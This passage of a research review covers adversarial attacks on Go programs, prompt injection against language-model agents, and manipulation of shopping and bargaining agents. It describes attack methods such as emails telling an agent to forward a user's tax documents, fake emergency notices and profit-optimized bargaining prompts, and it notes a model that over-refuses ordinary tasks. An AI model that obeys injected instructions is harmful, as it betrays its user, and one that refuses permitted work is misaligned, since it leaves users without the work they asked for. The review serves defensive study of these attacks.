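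*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On positions from 24 recorded games by the original attacker, the mixed network reduced the paper's measure of the attack's success from 70% to 24%. However, because the games were fixed, this did not test the network against an attacker that adapts to it. The pure transformer also looked fairly safe against the original attacker, which won only one game in forty until Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker.

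### Counting the cost

The table shows the main results against newly trained attackers. The last column compares the attacker's total training, including any inherited from earlier attackers, with the defender's.

| Defender | New attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of defender's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
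| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

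The transformer's 467% is high because its own training was short, at 563 GPU-days, and because the attacker's total includes 2,223 GPU-days of training carried over from the original. Retraining the attacker took only 409 GPU-days, so the percentage doesn't show that the transformer was especially hard to attack.

The small compute percentages can also mislead. The defender from the nine rounds took 28,296 GPU-days in total, including 21,681 for the original KataGo, 2,223 for the original attacker and about 4,109 for the attackers of the first eight rounds. Only 282 GPU-days, or 1% of the total, went into hardening the defender. The separately trained attacker took 1,401 GPU-days, which is less than 5% of the defender's total but about five times as much as the hardening.

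Over all nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much as training the defender to resist them. A developer therefore needs much less compute to defend against a known attack than to find a new one. Each attacker took so much compute because it needed a lot of practice to beat a strong program.

An outside attacker needs only one attack that works, but a developer can apply the results of its search to every copy of the program. The KataGo team also got many of its positions without having to search for them, because researchers and players had published their attacks.

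### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

According to a note on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, the team's training to fix blind spots and misjudged positions continued through 2025. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because a large enough ring with the right combination of features can still fool the network.

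KataGo has also released transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These gains are in ordinary play, and the announcement gives no results against cyclic attackers. The newer networks may well be more robust than the one Tseng and colleagues built, which trained for much less time and never practised on cyclic positions. Finding out would require training another attacker against them.

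凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (August 2026) reported that Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, had said in a livestream that people can beat the best programs by imitating the strange play of a weak attacking AI. He mentioned wins after giving the program nine stones. This matches what Pelrine did years earlier. But Ke didn't say which program he meant or how much search it used, so his remarks don't show that the latest KataGo is still vulnerable.

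A month earlier Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, had beaten KataGo two games to one. He won the last game by 11.5 points (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Shin received a two-stone handicap and apparently won through ordinary good play rather than a cyclic attack.

### A missing concept or too few examples?

Tseng and colleagues' results have two possible explanations. KataGo may have learned to handle the particular rings it met in training without learning the general idea of a ring, in which case new variants will keep beating it. Or its training may not have covered enough variants. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, since defending against each known attack takes so little compute.

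Wu's account supports the first explanation. An eye is an empty point enclosed by a group, and a group with two real eyes can't be captured. Players use a rule of thumb that an eye is usually false, meaning it doesn't count, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. The rule can fail when the group forms a loop, because the stones around the eye may also be connected through the rest of the loop. People find this confusing at first but usually understand it after an explanation and a few examples, while the network seems to need examples of each variation.

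According to *Go has been un-solved*, he also suspects a similar problem with liberties, which is that KataGo learned a way of counting them that works when the stones branch like a tree but fails when they form a cycle. Such a method might, for instance, count the same liberties twice as it goes round the cycle. In the discussion there, he points out that KataGo handles similar life-and-death problems when no large cycle is present, which suggests that the cycle causes the error.

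Some evidence suggests that training teaches the network more than a list of positions. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on a ring with those on nearly the same position with the ring broken. The activations differed mainly in a few channels of one layer. Training on cyclic positions changed those channels in a similar way to breaking the ring, so the network may have learned something about rings in general. The next attacker still beat it.

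A large enough collection might need more than a thousand attacks. In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu lists about ten features that can change a fight over a ring, such as its size, the kind of eye it has and whether the group inside is alive. Even with only two options for each feature, there would be 1,024 kinds of ring. Over the nine rounds, finding each attack took an average of 568 GPU-days. At that rate, finding one attack of every kind would take about 580,000 GPU-days, or 27 times the compute used to train the original KataGo.

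This estimate assumes that practice on one kind of ring doesn't help with any other, which is surely too pessimistic. It also assumes that searching for attacks will keep taking as much compute as it did. Tseng and colleagues propose looking for ways to find varied attacks with less compute, and they mention PSRO as a method that might discover and remove such weaknesses automatically. They also suggest updating the defender while attackers train against it, instead of keeping it frozen.

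The first explanation seems better supported for now, because defenders kept losing to rings that a human amateur would find no harder than the previous ones. But nine attackers that all descended from one another are a poor sample of possible attacks, so the experiment was unlikely to support the second explanation even if it were true.

If more examples are enough, each new attack should take more compute than the last at the same level of search. There is a hint of this in the nine rounds. The first attacker needed 238 GPU-days to reach practice games against a defender with 1,024 visits, while the ninth needed 1,005 GPU-days to reach 512 visits. However, Tseng and colleagues changed the settings between rounds. From the fourth round, the defender used a stronger method of choosing moves, and the ninth attacker had to win 90% of its practice games, up from 75%, before it could move beyond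 256 visits. Running more rounds with the same settings would show whether successful attacks take increasing amounts of compute.

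## Language-model agents under fixed and adaptive attack

KataGo's attackers could only place stones on a board, but an agent built on a language model reads text from strangers, which can contain instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material the agent will process, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, hoping that the agent will follow them as if they came from its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of unread emails. One of the emails tells the agent to forward the user's tax documents to an address the attacker controls.

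Language models are prone to following injected instructions because the user's request and the email reach the model as one stream of text, and the model can't reliably tell which parts it should obey. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that an agent can refuse a user who asks for something harmful, but refusing doesn't work here because the user is innocent and still wants the summary. The agent has to ignore the injected instruction and use the rest of the email. A good test therefore measures both the attack success rate and how often the agent finishes the user's task.

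The usual test for these agents is a fixed library of attack texts. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, combines 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, messaging, office and travel accounts with a standard set of injected instructions. Such a set takes little effort to run, and everyone who runs it faces the same attacks, so scores are easy to compare. A strong adaptive test takes much more work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that automated attacks on language models are slow, need a lot of tuning and often do worse than skilled people.

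### One attempt or fifteen

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much a short test can miss. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios, each with a job for the defender, text that the attacker controls and a rule for what counts as a failure. In one, the defender decides which papers a conference accepts, and the attacker writes the rebuttal to reviewers for a paper that scored too low. In another, a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its context and must not reveal it.

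Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, played both attacker and defender in every combination. Each pairing played five battles per scenario, for a total of 945. A battle lasted up to 15 rounds and ended at the first successful attack. After each round, the attacker received the defender's reply and feedback from the scoring program, then wrote a new attempt.

Each attempt reaches the defender in a new session, so it has no memory of earlier ones and can't detect that someone has already tried 14 times. This matches an attacker who can keep opening new sessions, like the seller with the mock shop. It also makes the defender a frozen policy, the kind that is easiest to attack.

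The table shows the attack success rate if scoring stops after a given round.

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

These figures come from the full paper. The abstract Jain and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, had slightly higher figures, with 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds.

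A one-round test would have made all three models look almost perfectly safe. The success rate was still rising at round 15, where Jain and colleagues stopped to save computation, so the last row is also a lower bound. The defenders in this test wrote down what they would do instead of using real tools, and the scoring program checked their answers.

### Adaptation or more attempts?

The attackers may have done better over 15 rounds because they learned from the defender's replies, or just because they had 15 chances. Across all 945 battles, the first attempt succeeded three times, or once in 315. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 15 of them would succeed in

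$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{315}\right)^{15} \approx 4.7\%$$

of battles, which is less than half of the 11.4% that the attackers actually reached. But three successes are a weak basis for any estimate.

In three scenarios, Jain and colleagues also directly compared attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies with attackers who could not. Both groups had 15 attempts per battle. Attackers with this history won 13 of 36 battles, while those without it won none of 36, despite making 540 attempts in total. This is good evidence that adaptation caused most of the rise in these scenarios.

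I would be cautious about extending this to all 21 scenarios, if only because the three were among the easier ones to attack.

Opus also won 11 of the 13 battles, while GPT-5.4 won only two of its 18 with history, so feedback seems to help mainly an attacker that can use it well. A model without access to its earlier attempts may keep writing much the same attack, so fifteen deliberately varied attacks might have done better without any feedback.

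In some tests, attackers succeed more often when they get more attempts. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. An adaptive attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The observed rates are lower, so repetition alone could explain the rise, and some cases must have been much harder to attack than others.

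In another experiment on three scenarios, memory helped the defender: Opus won 31 of 54 battles against defenders without memory and 17 of 54 against defenders that remembered the earlier rounds. Most of the improvement came from the scenario where the defender extracts tasks from meeting notes. The attacker's wins there fell from 13 of 18 to one, compared with a fall from 13 to 11 in the password scenario.

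When the researchers rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a defender with a memory, the attacker won only eight of 54. The new instructions were probably poor, because an attacker that knows about the memory could still use the old instructions, and so should do at least as well as one that doesn't. The 17 wins with the old instructions are therefore a better guide to how vulnerable these defenders are.

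### No model is safest everywhere

Opus and GPT-5.4 had similar overall results but very different weaknesses. In the password scenario, attackers beat Opus in 9 of 15 battles and each of the other two models in 1. In the conference scenario, they beat Gemini in 8 of 15 and the others in none. Jain and colleagues repeated both scenarios with 60 battles per defender. Opus gave up the password in 30 battles, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. Gemini accepted the paper in 26, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Opus in none.

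Kendall's W measures agreement among rankings, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). When each scenario is used to rank the three defenders, W is 0.13 (0.21 in the conference abstract). Some of this disagreement is noise, because each defender fought only 15 battles per scenario, but the repeated tests show that at least two of the differences are real. A developer who chooses a model by its average score could easily pick the worst one for a particular job.

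The scoring rule can also change how the models rank. A broader rule that counts forbidden text anywhere in the output raises the total from 108 successes to 152 and makes Opus look worse than GPT-5.4, at 15.2% against 10.8%. Some of the extra cases are real leaks, while others only repeat text the attacker supplied. In *Securing Agents in the Wild*, a talk on a related competition, Jain warned that simple scoring rules often mistake safe refusals for successful attacks.

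Jain and colleagues also pooled the three attackers, which together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best single attacker (up to 2.4 times in the abstract). This is not strong evidence that variety helps, because the pool also included three times as many battles. Every successful input was different, so the count equals the number of wins, and the best attacker would probably have found more than the pool did if given three times the battles.

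Counting the scenarios in which an attacker won at least once is more informative. Opus alone won in seven scenarios against itself, eight against GPT-5.4 and nine against Gemini. All three attackers together won in seven, nine and twelve. GPT-5.4 was the weakest attacker overall, yet it won 8 of 15 battles in a scenario where a shopkeeper in a game must not give goods away, and Opus won none there. Pooling can therefore find weaknesses that a stronger attacker misses, although the gain is smaller than the headline figure suggests. (How testers should use this comes later.)

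### Replaying old attacks

A fixed library usually consists of attacks that worked on an earlier model. To test how well such attacks carry over, Jain and colleagues saved the attacker's messages from 62 battles it had won and replayed each sequence three times against each of the three models. The sequences worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten and in 12% of trials against the other two.

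A new model could therefore do well on a library of old attacks simply because none of them were written for it. Attacks also transferred better in one direction than the other. Those found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

### Hardening by prompt

The easiest way to harden an agent is to change its instructions. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the main part of its input over later additions that contradict it. When Opus attacked again, with 15 new rounds per battle, its success rate across six scenarios fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. The rate fell to zero in the conference and shopkeeper scenarios, with 45 battles in each, but didn't change in the password scenario, presumably because the added paragraph doesn't address keeping secrets.

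The code around a model also affects how well it resists attack. In an open competition, teams wrote defenders for the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, and practised on ten scenarios before facing other teams' attackers on the 21 test scenarios. Excluding two defenders that often crashed, attack success rates ranged from 8.5% to 32.2%. The rate against the organizers' basic defender was 29.6%, so good design made a large difference, at least against attackers with ten rounds.

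### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues gave attackers far more resources. In October 2025 they reported attacks on 12 published defences, some built to resist prompt injection and others to resist users who ask for harmful content. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

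The result held for several kinds of defence:

- Two defences, one that marks trusted text with special symbols and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but over 95% of adaptive ones.
- Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, went from 2% to 96%.
- Of four detectors that screen text for attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%.
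- A defence that relies on a hidden test failed 76% of the time against an attacker that didn't know about it, and 95% against one that did.

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of cases, the human attackers collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. Even a strong automated attack can therefore miss weaknesses that people find.

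The jump from 2% to 96% reflects both adaptation and many more attempts. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not what breaking it would cost. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt one of the automated attacks with cheaper models and could run up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo tasks for less than $200.

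### Long interactions

An attacker may also be able to spread its influence over many steps of a task. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 644 test cases to study this and compares a standard single injection with an attack that adapts to the agent's behaviour over up to five turns.

| Agent | Single injection | Several adaptive turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
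| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.1 is the most worrying case because it looked safe under the single injection. Claude resisted both attacks, but an attack that planted false information in its long-term memory worked 38.8% of the time. In further tests on GPT-4o and Qwen-3, giving the attacker more turns raised its success rate more than giving it longer to improve each message.

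Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences for single attacks don't reliably work in long interactions, but their results are more mixed. Repeating the user's request at every step barely lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5.1, from 21.5% to 20.8%. A detector for malicious instructions lowered it to 2.8%, and lowered the rate on Qwen-3 from 93.1% to 6.9%. The same detector did much less against false memories, lowering the success rate on GPT-5.1 only from 51.3% to 38.5%. Nasr and colleagues beat similar detectors by optimizing attacks against them, so even the large reductions may not hold against adaptive attacks.

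### Training on optimized attacks

Meta-SecAlign was trained on attacks written from a fixed template. Chen and colleagues instead used another language model to search for a strong attack on each training example, with eight candidates in each of 30 rounds. The attacks targeted the current version of the defender, which the researchers then trained on the strongest attack.

They also changed what the defender learns to imitate. Meta-SecAlign's training rewards safe answers but keeps the model close to its original behaviour, including its behaviour when under attack, which is exactly what needs to change. An ideal defender would answer an attacked input as the original model answers the same input without the injection:

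$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y \mid x_{\text{attacked}}) = \pi_{\text{original}}(y \mid x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to input $x$. Nobody has an ideal defender to copy, but the developer can compute the right-hand side by running the original model on the clean input, which is still available because the developer added the injection. The new method, SecPO, keeps the defender close to that target.

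The table shows attack success against three versions of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters.

| Test | Original model | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, up to 800 adaptive attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Simple text tasks, fixed attacks | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Simple text tasks, up to 800 adaptive attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
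| Simple text tasks, newly trained attacker | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |

The two hardened models, Meta-SecAlign and SecPO, show similar resistance to the fixed attacks. Under adaptive attack, Meta-SecAlign is almost as vulnerable as the original model on AgentDojo, while SecPO is far more resistant. SecPO also completed about as many ordinary tasks as the original model.

Unlike most of the hardened robots, these models faced new attacks after their training had ended. For the last row, Chen and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each version. The AgentDojo figure of 8.8% is less certain because it represents seven of 80 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 17%. The attack budgets were also small compared with those in Go. The trained attacker started from a small language model and practised on 100 examples, so a longer search might find more successful attacks.

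The 27-billion-parameter model had trained on a fixed library of attacks that Chen and colleagues had found against a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. With Meta-SecAlign's training objective, this library reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on simple text tasks only from 93.7% to 60.9%. With the new objective, the rate fell to 13.3%, about the same as the 12.3% for the smaller model that had trained on live attacks. A fixed library can therefore teach resistance that survives adaptive attack, if its attacks are strong and the training uses them well. This supports the idea that language models can generalize from known manipulations in a way that the Go programs did not.

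He et al. found that a more successful attacker isn't always better to train against. They compared two learned attackers on a small Qwen model. During training, one succeeded in 69% of its attempts and the other in 33%. The strongest of three new attacks then succeeded 47.5% of the time against the model trained on the more successful attacker's output, and 27.5% of the time against the model trained on the other's.

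The PIPETTE paper's explanation is that a learned attacker tends to find one working strategy and reword it thousands of times. A defender that trains on those versions may fix only one weakness, much as eighty opponents in Laser Tag could all have found the same trick. PIPETTE therefore rewards the attacker for successful attacks that don't resemble combinations of earlier ones. Adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against the hardened agents between 0% and 10% of the time, depending on the model, and the agents remained about as useful as before.

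Large developers use similar methods but publish less about the results. OpenAI trained an attacker by reinforcement learning against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. Before committing to an attack, the attacker can test an idea in a simulator and read the agent's private reasoning, an advantage that outsiders don't have. It found strategies that had not come up in OpenAI's tests with human attackers, and OpenAI retrained the agent on them. OpenAI's announcement gives no success rates before or after, so we can't tell how much the retraining helped. OpenAI says prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

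Chen and colleagues don't consider the problem solved either, although they report that their model matches GPT-5.5 under the adaptive AgentDojo attack. They also found that some models achieve safety by refusing too much. Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of the ordinary tasks in one benchmark, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and excessive refusals explained much of the difference.

### Limits outside the model

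Another approach is to limit the damage if an attacker manipulates the model. An ordinary program sits between the model and its tools and checks every action against a fixed set of rules before it takes effect. Text that persuades the model can't change which actions the rules allow.

Progent, one such system, checks each tool call against a list of permissions, so an agent asked to summarize emails might be allowed to read them but not send any. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks both before the agent uses the data in an action. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. CaMeL stopped every attack of the kind it was built for, and an agent using it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without it.

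In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues warned that developers had validated these systems only on static benchmarks, the same method that had made the 12 earlier defences look strong. They qualify this warning in the body of their paper. Progent's developers had tried some adaptive attacks, which succeeded between 0.5% and 4.2% of the time, and another group had retested Progent and CaMeL on harder tasks. But no one had independently tested many such systems against strong, optimized attackers.

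Narisetty and colleagues ran an initial adaptive attack on Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They targeted the only part of Progent that isn't a fixed rule, a language model that can update the permissions during a task. With Progent, the standard attack's success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

An attacker could always fall back on the standard attack, so 4.2% is the more useful figure. The lower result for the adaptive attack suggests that this attack was weak, and it was only a single handwritten template with no optimization. The protection also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, but they acknowledge these limits and don't claim to have settled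 the question.

Fixed rules are harder to attack than a detector because an attacker has to do its damage through actions that the rules allow. But some tasks give an attacker many ways to do that. If a user wants meeting requests added to a calendar, text from a stranger has to trigger an action. Some systems then ask the user to approve the action, but people who see many approval requests may stop reading them. Rules about actions also can't stop an agent from writing a misleading summary. If an agent has permission to spend up to $100 on running shoes, the rules won't stop a seller from persuading it to pay $100 for a pair worth $60. The seller can do this without injecting any instructions.

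## Shopping and bargaining agents facing scripted and profit-seeking opponents

To win a sale or a better price, a seller can invent an award, warn that a rival's food is unsafe or claim that its payment system can't go below a certain price. Researchers study these tactics in simulated markets and bargaining games, where they know what each deal is worth to both sides and can measure what the agent loses.

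### Five written tricks

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which some language-model agents shop for customers and others represent businesses. The customers want food from Mexican restaurants or work from building contractors. A shopping agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. The purchase has value only if it includes everything the customer asked for, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating.

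To test resistance to manipulation, the researchers wrote different kinds of text into the businesses' descriptions. They count six strategies, but one is an honest description that serves as a control. The other five are:

- Authority: fake awards and certificates.
- Social proof: invented reviews and claims of popularity.
- Loss aversion: warnings about competitors, such as a risk of food poisoning.
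- Basic prompt injection: an instruction to choose this business whatever else is on offer.
- Strong prompt injection: a fake emergency notice that tells the agent to avoid named competitors.

The table combines the results in the paper with those in Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* announcement.

| Shopping agent | Authority, social proof, loss aversion | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
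| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Strong version partly worked in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Redirected all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Clear effect | Redirected all payments |
| Qwen3-4B | Clear effect | Redirected all payments |
| Qwen3-14B | Too few purchases to tell | Too few purchases to tell |

The best result is Sonnet 4's in the announcement but Sonnet 4.5's in the paper. Qwen3-14B rarely managed to pay anyone, so counting only payments to manipulative businesses would have made it look very resistant.

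Sonnet 4.5's result is good evidence that these five texts don't work on it in these two markets. But nobody wrote the texts with Sonnet in mind, and no business rewrote its description after losing a sale. Bansal and colleagues note that their markets were static, with neither side learning from earlier results.

The same study found a weakness that none of the five tricks exploited. Every model chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o took the first offer every time in some tests. A business could therefore win Sonnet's purchases without fake awards by replying before its competitors. An attacker optimized for sales would probably discover this quickly, and customers would lose out whenever a slower business had a better offer.

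### Longer and different lists

Some of the same researchers at Microsoft later tried a much larger set of tricks. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues used a language model to write about 30,000 bargaining tactics, each inspired by one of 2,500 Wikipedia articles. Many were absurd. One buyer claimed that an international treaty capped the price of coffee beans, and another claimed that a mathematical limit in its payment software stopped it from paying more.

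The seller in these tests had ten coffee beans, which it valued at $4 each and the buyer valued at $8 each, so any price in between benefited both. When GPT-5 played both sides without special tactics, all 1,000 negotiations ended in that range. When the buyer used the generated tactics, GPT-5 as seller made a loss in 0.5% of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%.

Huang and colleagues describe the tactics as consistently successful against leading models, even though the failure rate was only one in 200. That rate is an average over thousands of tactics, most of which failed. A real buyer would reuse the few that worked and could earn far more than the average suggests. The researchers did not optimize tactics against each seller, so these results come from a very large set of held-out attacks.

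Testing a model against a list of different kinds of manipulation can also change whether it appears resistant. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) steered several Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro by truthfully stating that a product lacked a made-up ingredient and adding a simulated search result that linked the ingredient to disease.

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents in nine simulated online shops that steered them toward certain products. The shops used eight common methods, including sponsored placement, fees that appear late and claims that stock is running out. Each request had exactly one best product, and the catalogue was the same with and without the steering. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time without steering and 17.3% with it.

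The success rate of the strongest agent in that comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol with little reasoning, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. In a smaller test, more reasoning raised its success under steering from 51.7% to 90.0%. But in a shop with 2,112 products, the version with more reasoning fell from 90% to zero, and it never looked beyond the first of 88 pages of results.

Li and colleagues then required the agent to determine exactly what the user wanted before browsing and to check its decision before buying. Its success rate in the large shop rose from zero to 80% against the same eight methods, but a shop that knew about this procedure could look for ways around it.

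### Refusing the first suggestion

An agent can also resist a manipulator at first and give in later. *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulation on a simplified map of New York, where 150 navigators try to reach their destinations while 100 persuaders try to talk them into passing advertising billboards. The navigators don't know who is a persuader. Both sides use a small model, Qwen3-4B, and the researchers retrained both sides ten times on the results of earlier journeys.

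Navigators immediately rejected more than 90% of the persuaders' suggestions, but even in the best round, 70.7% of navigators passed a billboard at some point. In a later analysis of 1,500 journeys, 84.6% of the navigators that had rejected their first malicious suggestion were manipulated afterwards.

A high refusal rate and a high failure rate are compatible because the persuaders can keep trying. If a navigator independently refuses each suggestion with probability 0.9, the chance that it accepts at least one of twelve is

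$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 72\%.$$

A test that scored each message separately would give this navigator 90%, although it gives in on most journeys.

The 84.6% figure may overstate manipulation, because the study's main measure counts every navigator that passes a billboard, including any that would have gone that way without advice. Manipulation was more common among navigators that met several persuaders (94.8%) than among those that met one (56.6%), but longer journeys bring both more encounters and more chances to pass a billboard by accident. Sinha and colleagues call their analysis heuristic and don't claim it establishes causes. All the agents came from one family of small models, so other agents could behave quite differently.

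### Sellers that set prices for profit

None of the shops and businesses above changed its offers in response to what a particular agent tended to buy. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) studied sellers that do. A language-model buyer chooses between subscriptions from two sellers, or buys nothing. Each seller picks one of three markups and one of three ways to describe its fees. Every description is complete and correct, but some make the total price harder to work out.

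Ning compared two aids for the buyer, a calculator and a verified total for each offer. Across all 81 combinations of the sellers' choices, weighted equally, the buyer picked the best offer 84.00% of the time with the calculator and 68.57% with the totals. A developer who tested both on this fixed set of choices would choose the calculator.

Ning then worked out which combinations could persist in a correlated equilibrium if both sellers wanted to maximize profit. A correlated equilibrium is like a Nash equilibrium, except that the sellers' choices may be coordinated. In the equilibrium that was worst for the buyer, the buyer gained an average of 53.06 with the totals and 32.92 with the calculator. The buyer with the calculator made fewer mistakes, but apparently made them where sellers could profit more from them.

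This reversal resembles the one in rock-paper-scissors, where the defender that scored best against the library was not the hardest to exploit. The evidence is weak, though. When Ning repeated the equilibrium calculation on resampled scenarios, the difference between the two methods ranged from 33.77 in favour of the totals to 13.32 in favour of the calculator. The sellers also had only nine options each and could not talk to the buyer.

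### An opponent that learns from profit alone

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026; a different team from the Go researchers) gave the opponent much more freedom. Their attacker bargains with the defender in ordinary language, and an automatic search improves the attacker's instructions using only its profit as feedback. Nobody tells the attacker which tricks to try, and no judge decides whether its messages count as manipulation. The researchers call this profit-driven red teaming, where "red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

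They used four two-player games of up to ten turns each. On every turn, a player can send a message, make a move or do both.

- In ultimatum bargaining, the players divide 100 points. Each has a cost of 30 if they agree, and both get zero if they don't.
- In the first-price auction, each player submits one sealed bid for an item worth 30 to either of them. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid.
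- In bilateral trade, the attacker wants to rent computing power that is worth 80 to it and costs the seller 40 to provide. They negotiate a price or walk away.
- In the provision-point game, a shared project costs 100 and is worth 70 to each player. Each privately commits a contribution. If the total falls short, both get their money back and the project fails.

A player's surplus is what it receives minus what it pays or gives up.

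The attacker was always GPT-5.2. It began with a plain prompt that explained the rules and told it to maximize its own payoff. The search then worked as follows:

1. Write three new variants of each prompt in the current set.
2. Play several games with each variant against the frozen defender.
3. Keep the four variants that earned the highest average profit.
4. Repeat, for five rounds in all.

These settings allow at most about 60 variants, far fewer than the 800 attempts Chen and colleagues allowed in their prompt-injection tests. But each variant is a plan for a whole conversation, so the attacker can still respond to what the defender does. Training the attacker's network by reinforcement learning might find stronger strategies.

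Wang and colleagues ran the search separately for six defenders in each of the four games. They then played 20 new games with the original attacker and 20 with the optimized one. The new games matter because an attacker chosen by search has usually had some luck in the games used to choose it.

### Agreeing to a loss

The ultimatum game shows the damage most clearly. If the attacker gets $x$ of the 100 points, the surpluses in any agreement add up to

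$$(x - 30) + (100 - x - 30) = 40.$$

An even split gives each player 20. The original attacker averaged between 20.25 and 22 against the six defenders, so it got roughly half.

The optimized attacker averaged 65 points against GPT-OSS-120B. To earn that, it has to take 95 points and leave the defender with 5. The defender's cost is 30, so it ends up with −25, whereas refusing would have left it with zero.

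| Defender | Original attacker's surplus | Optimized attacker's surplus | Defender's surplus against optimized attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 |

For the first five defenders, the last two columns add up to 40, as they should if every game ended in agreement. For GPT-5.2 they add up to only 26. A failed negotiation gives both players zero, so GPT-5.2 probably reached agreement in $26/40 = 65\%$ of its games, or 13 out of 20. Wang and colleagues don't report this rate, and the inference assumes that both averages come from the same 20 games.

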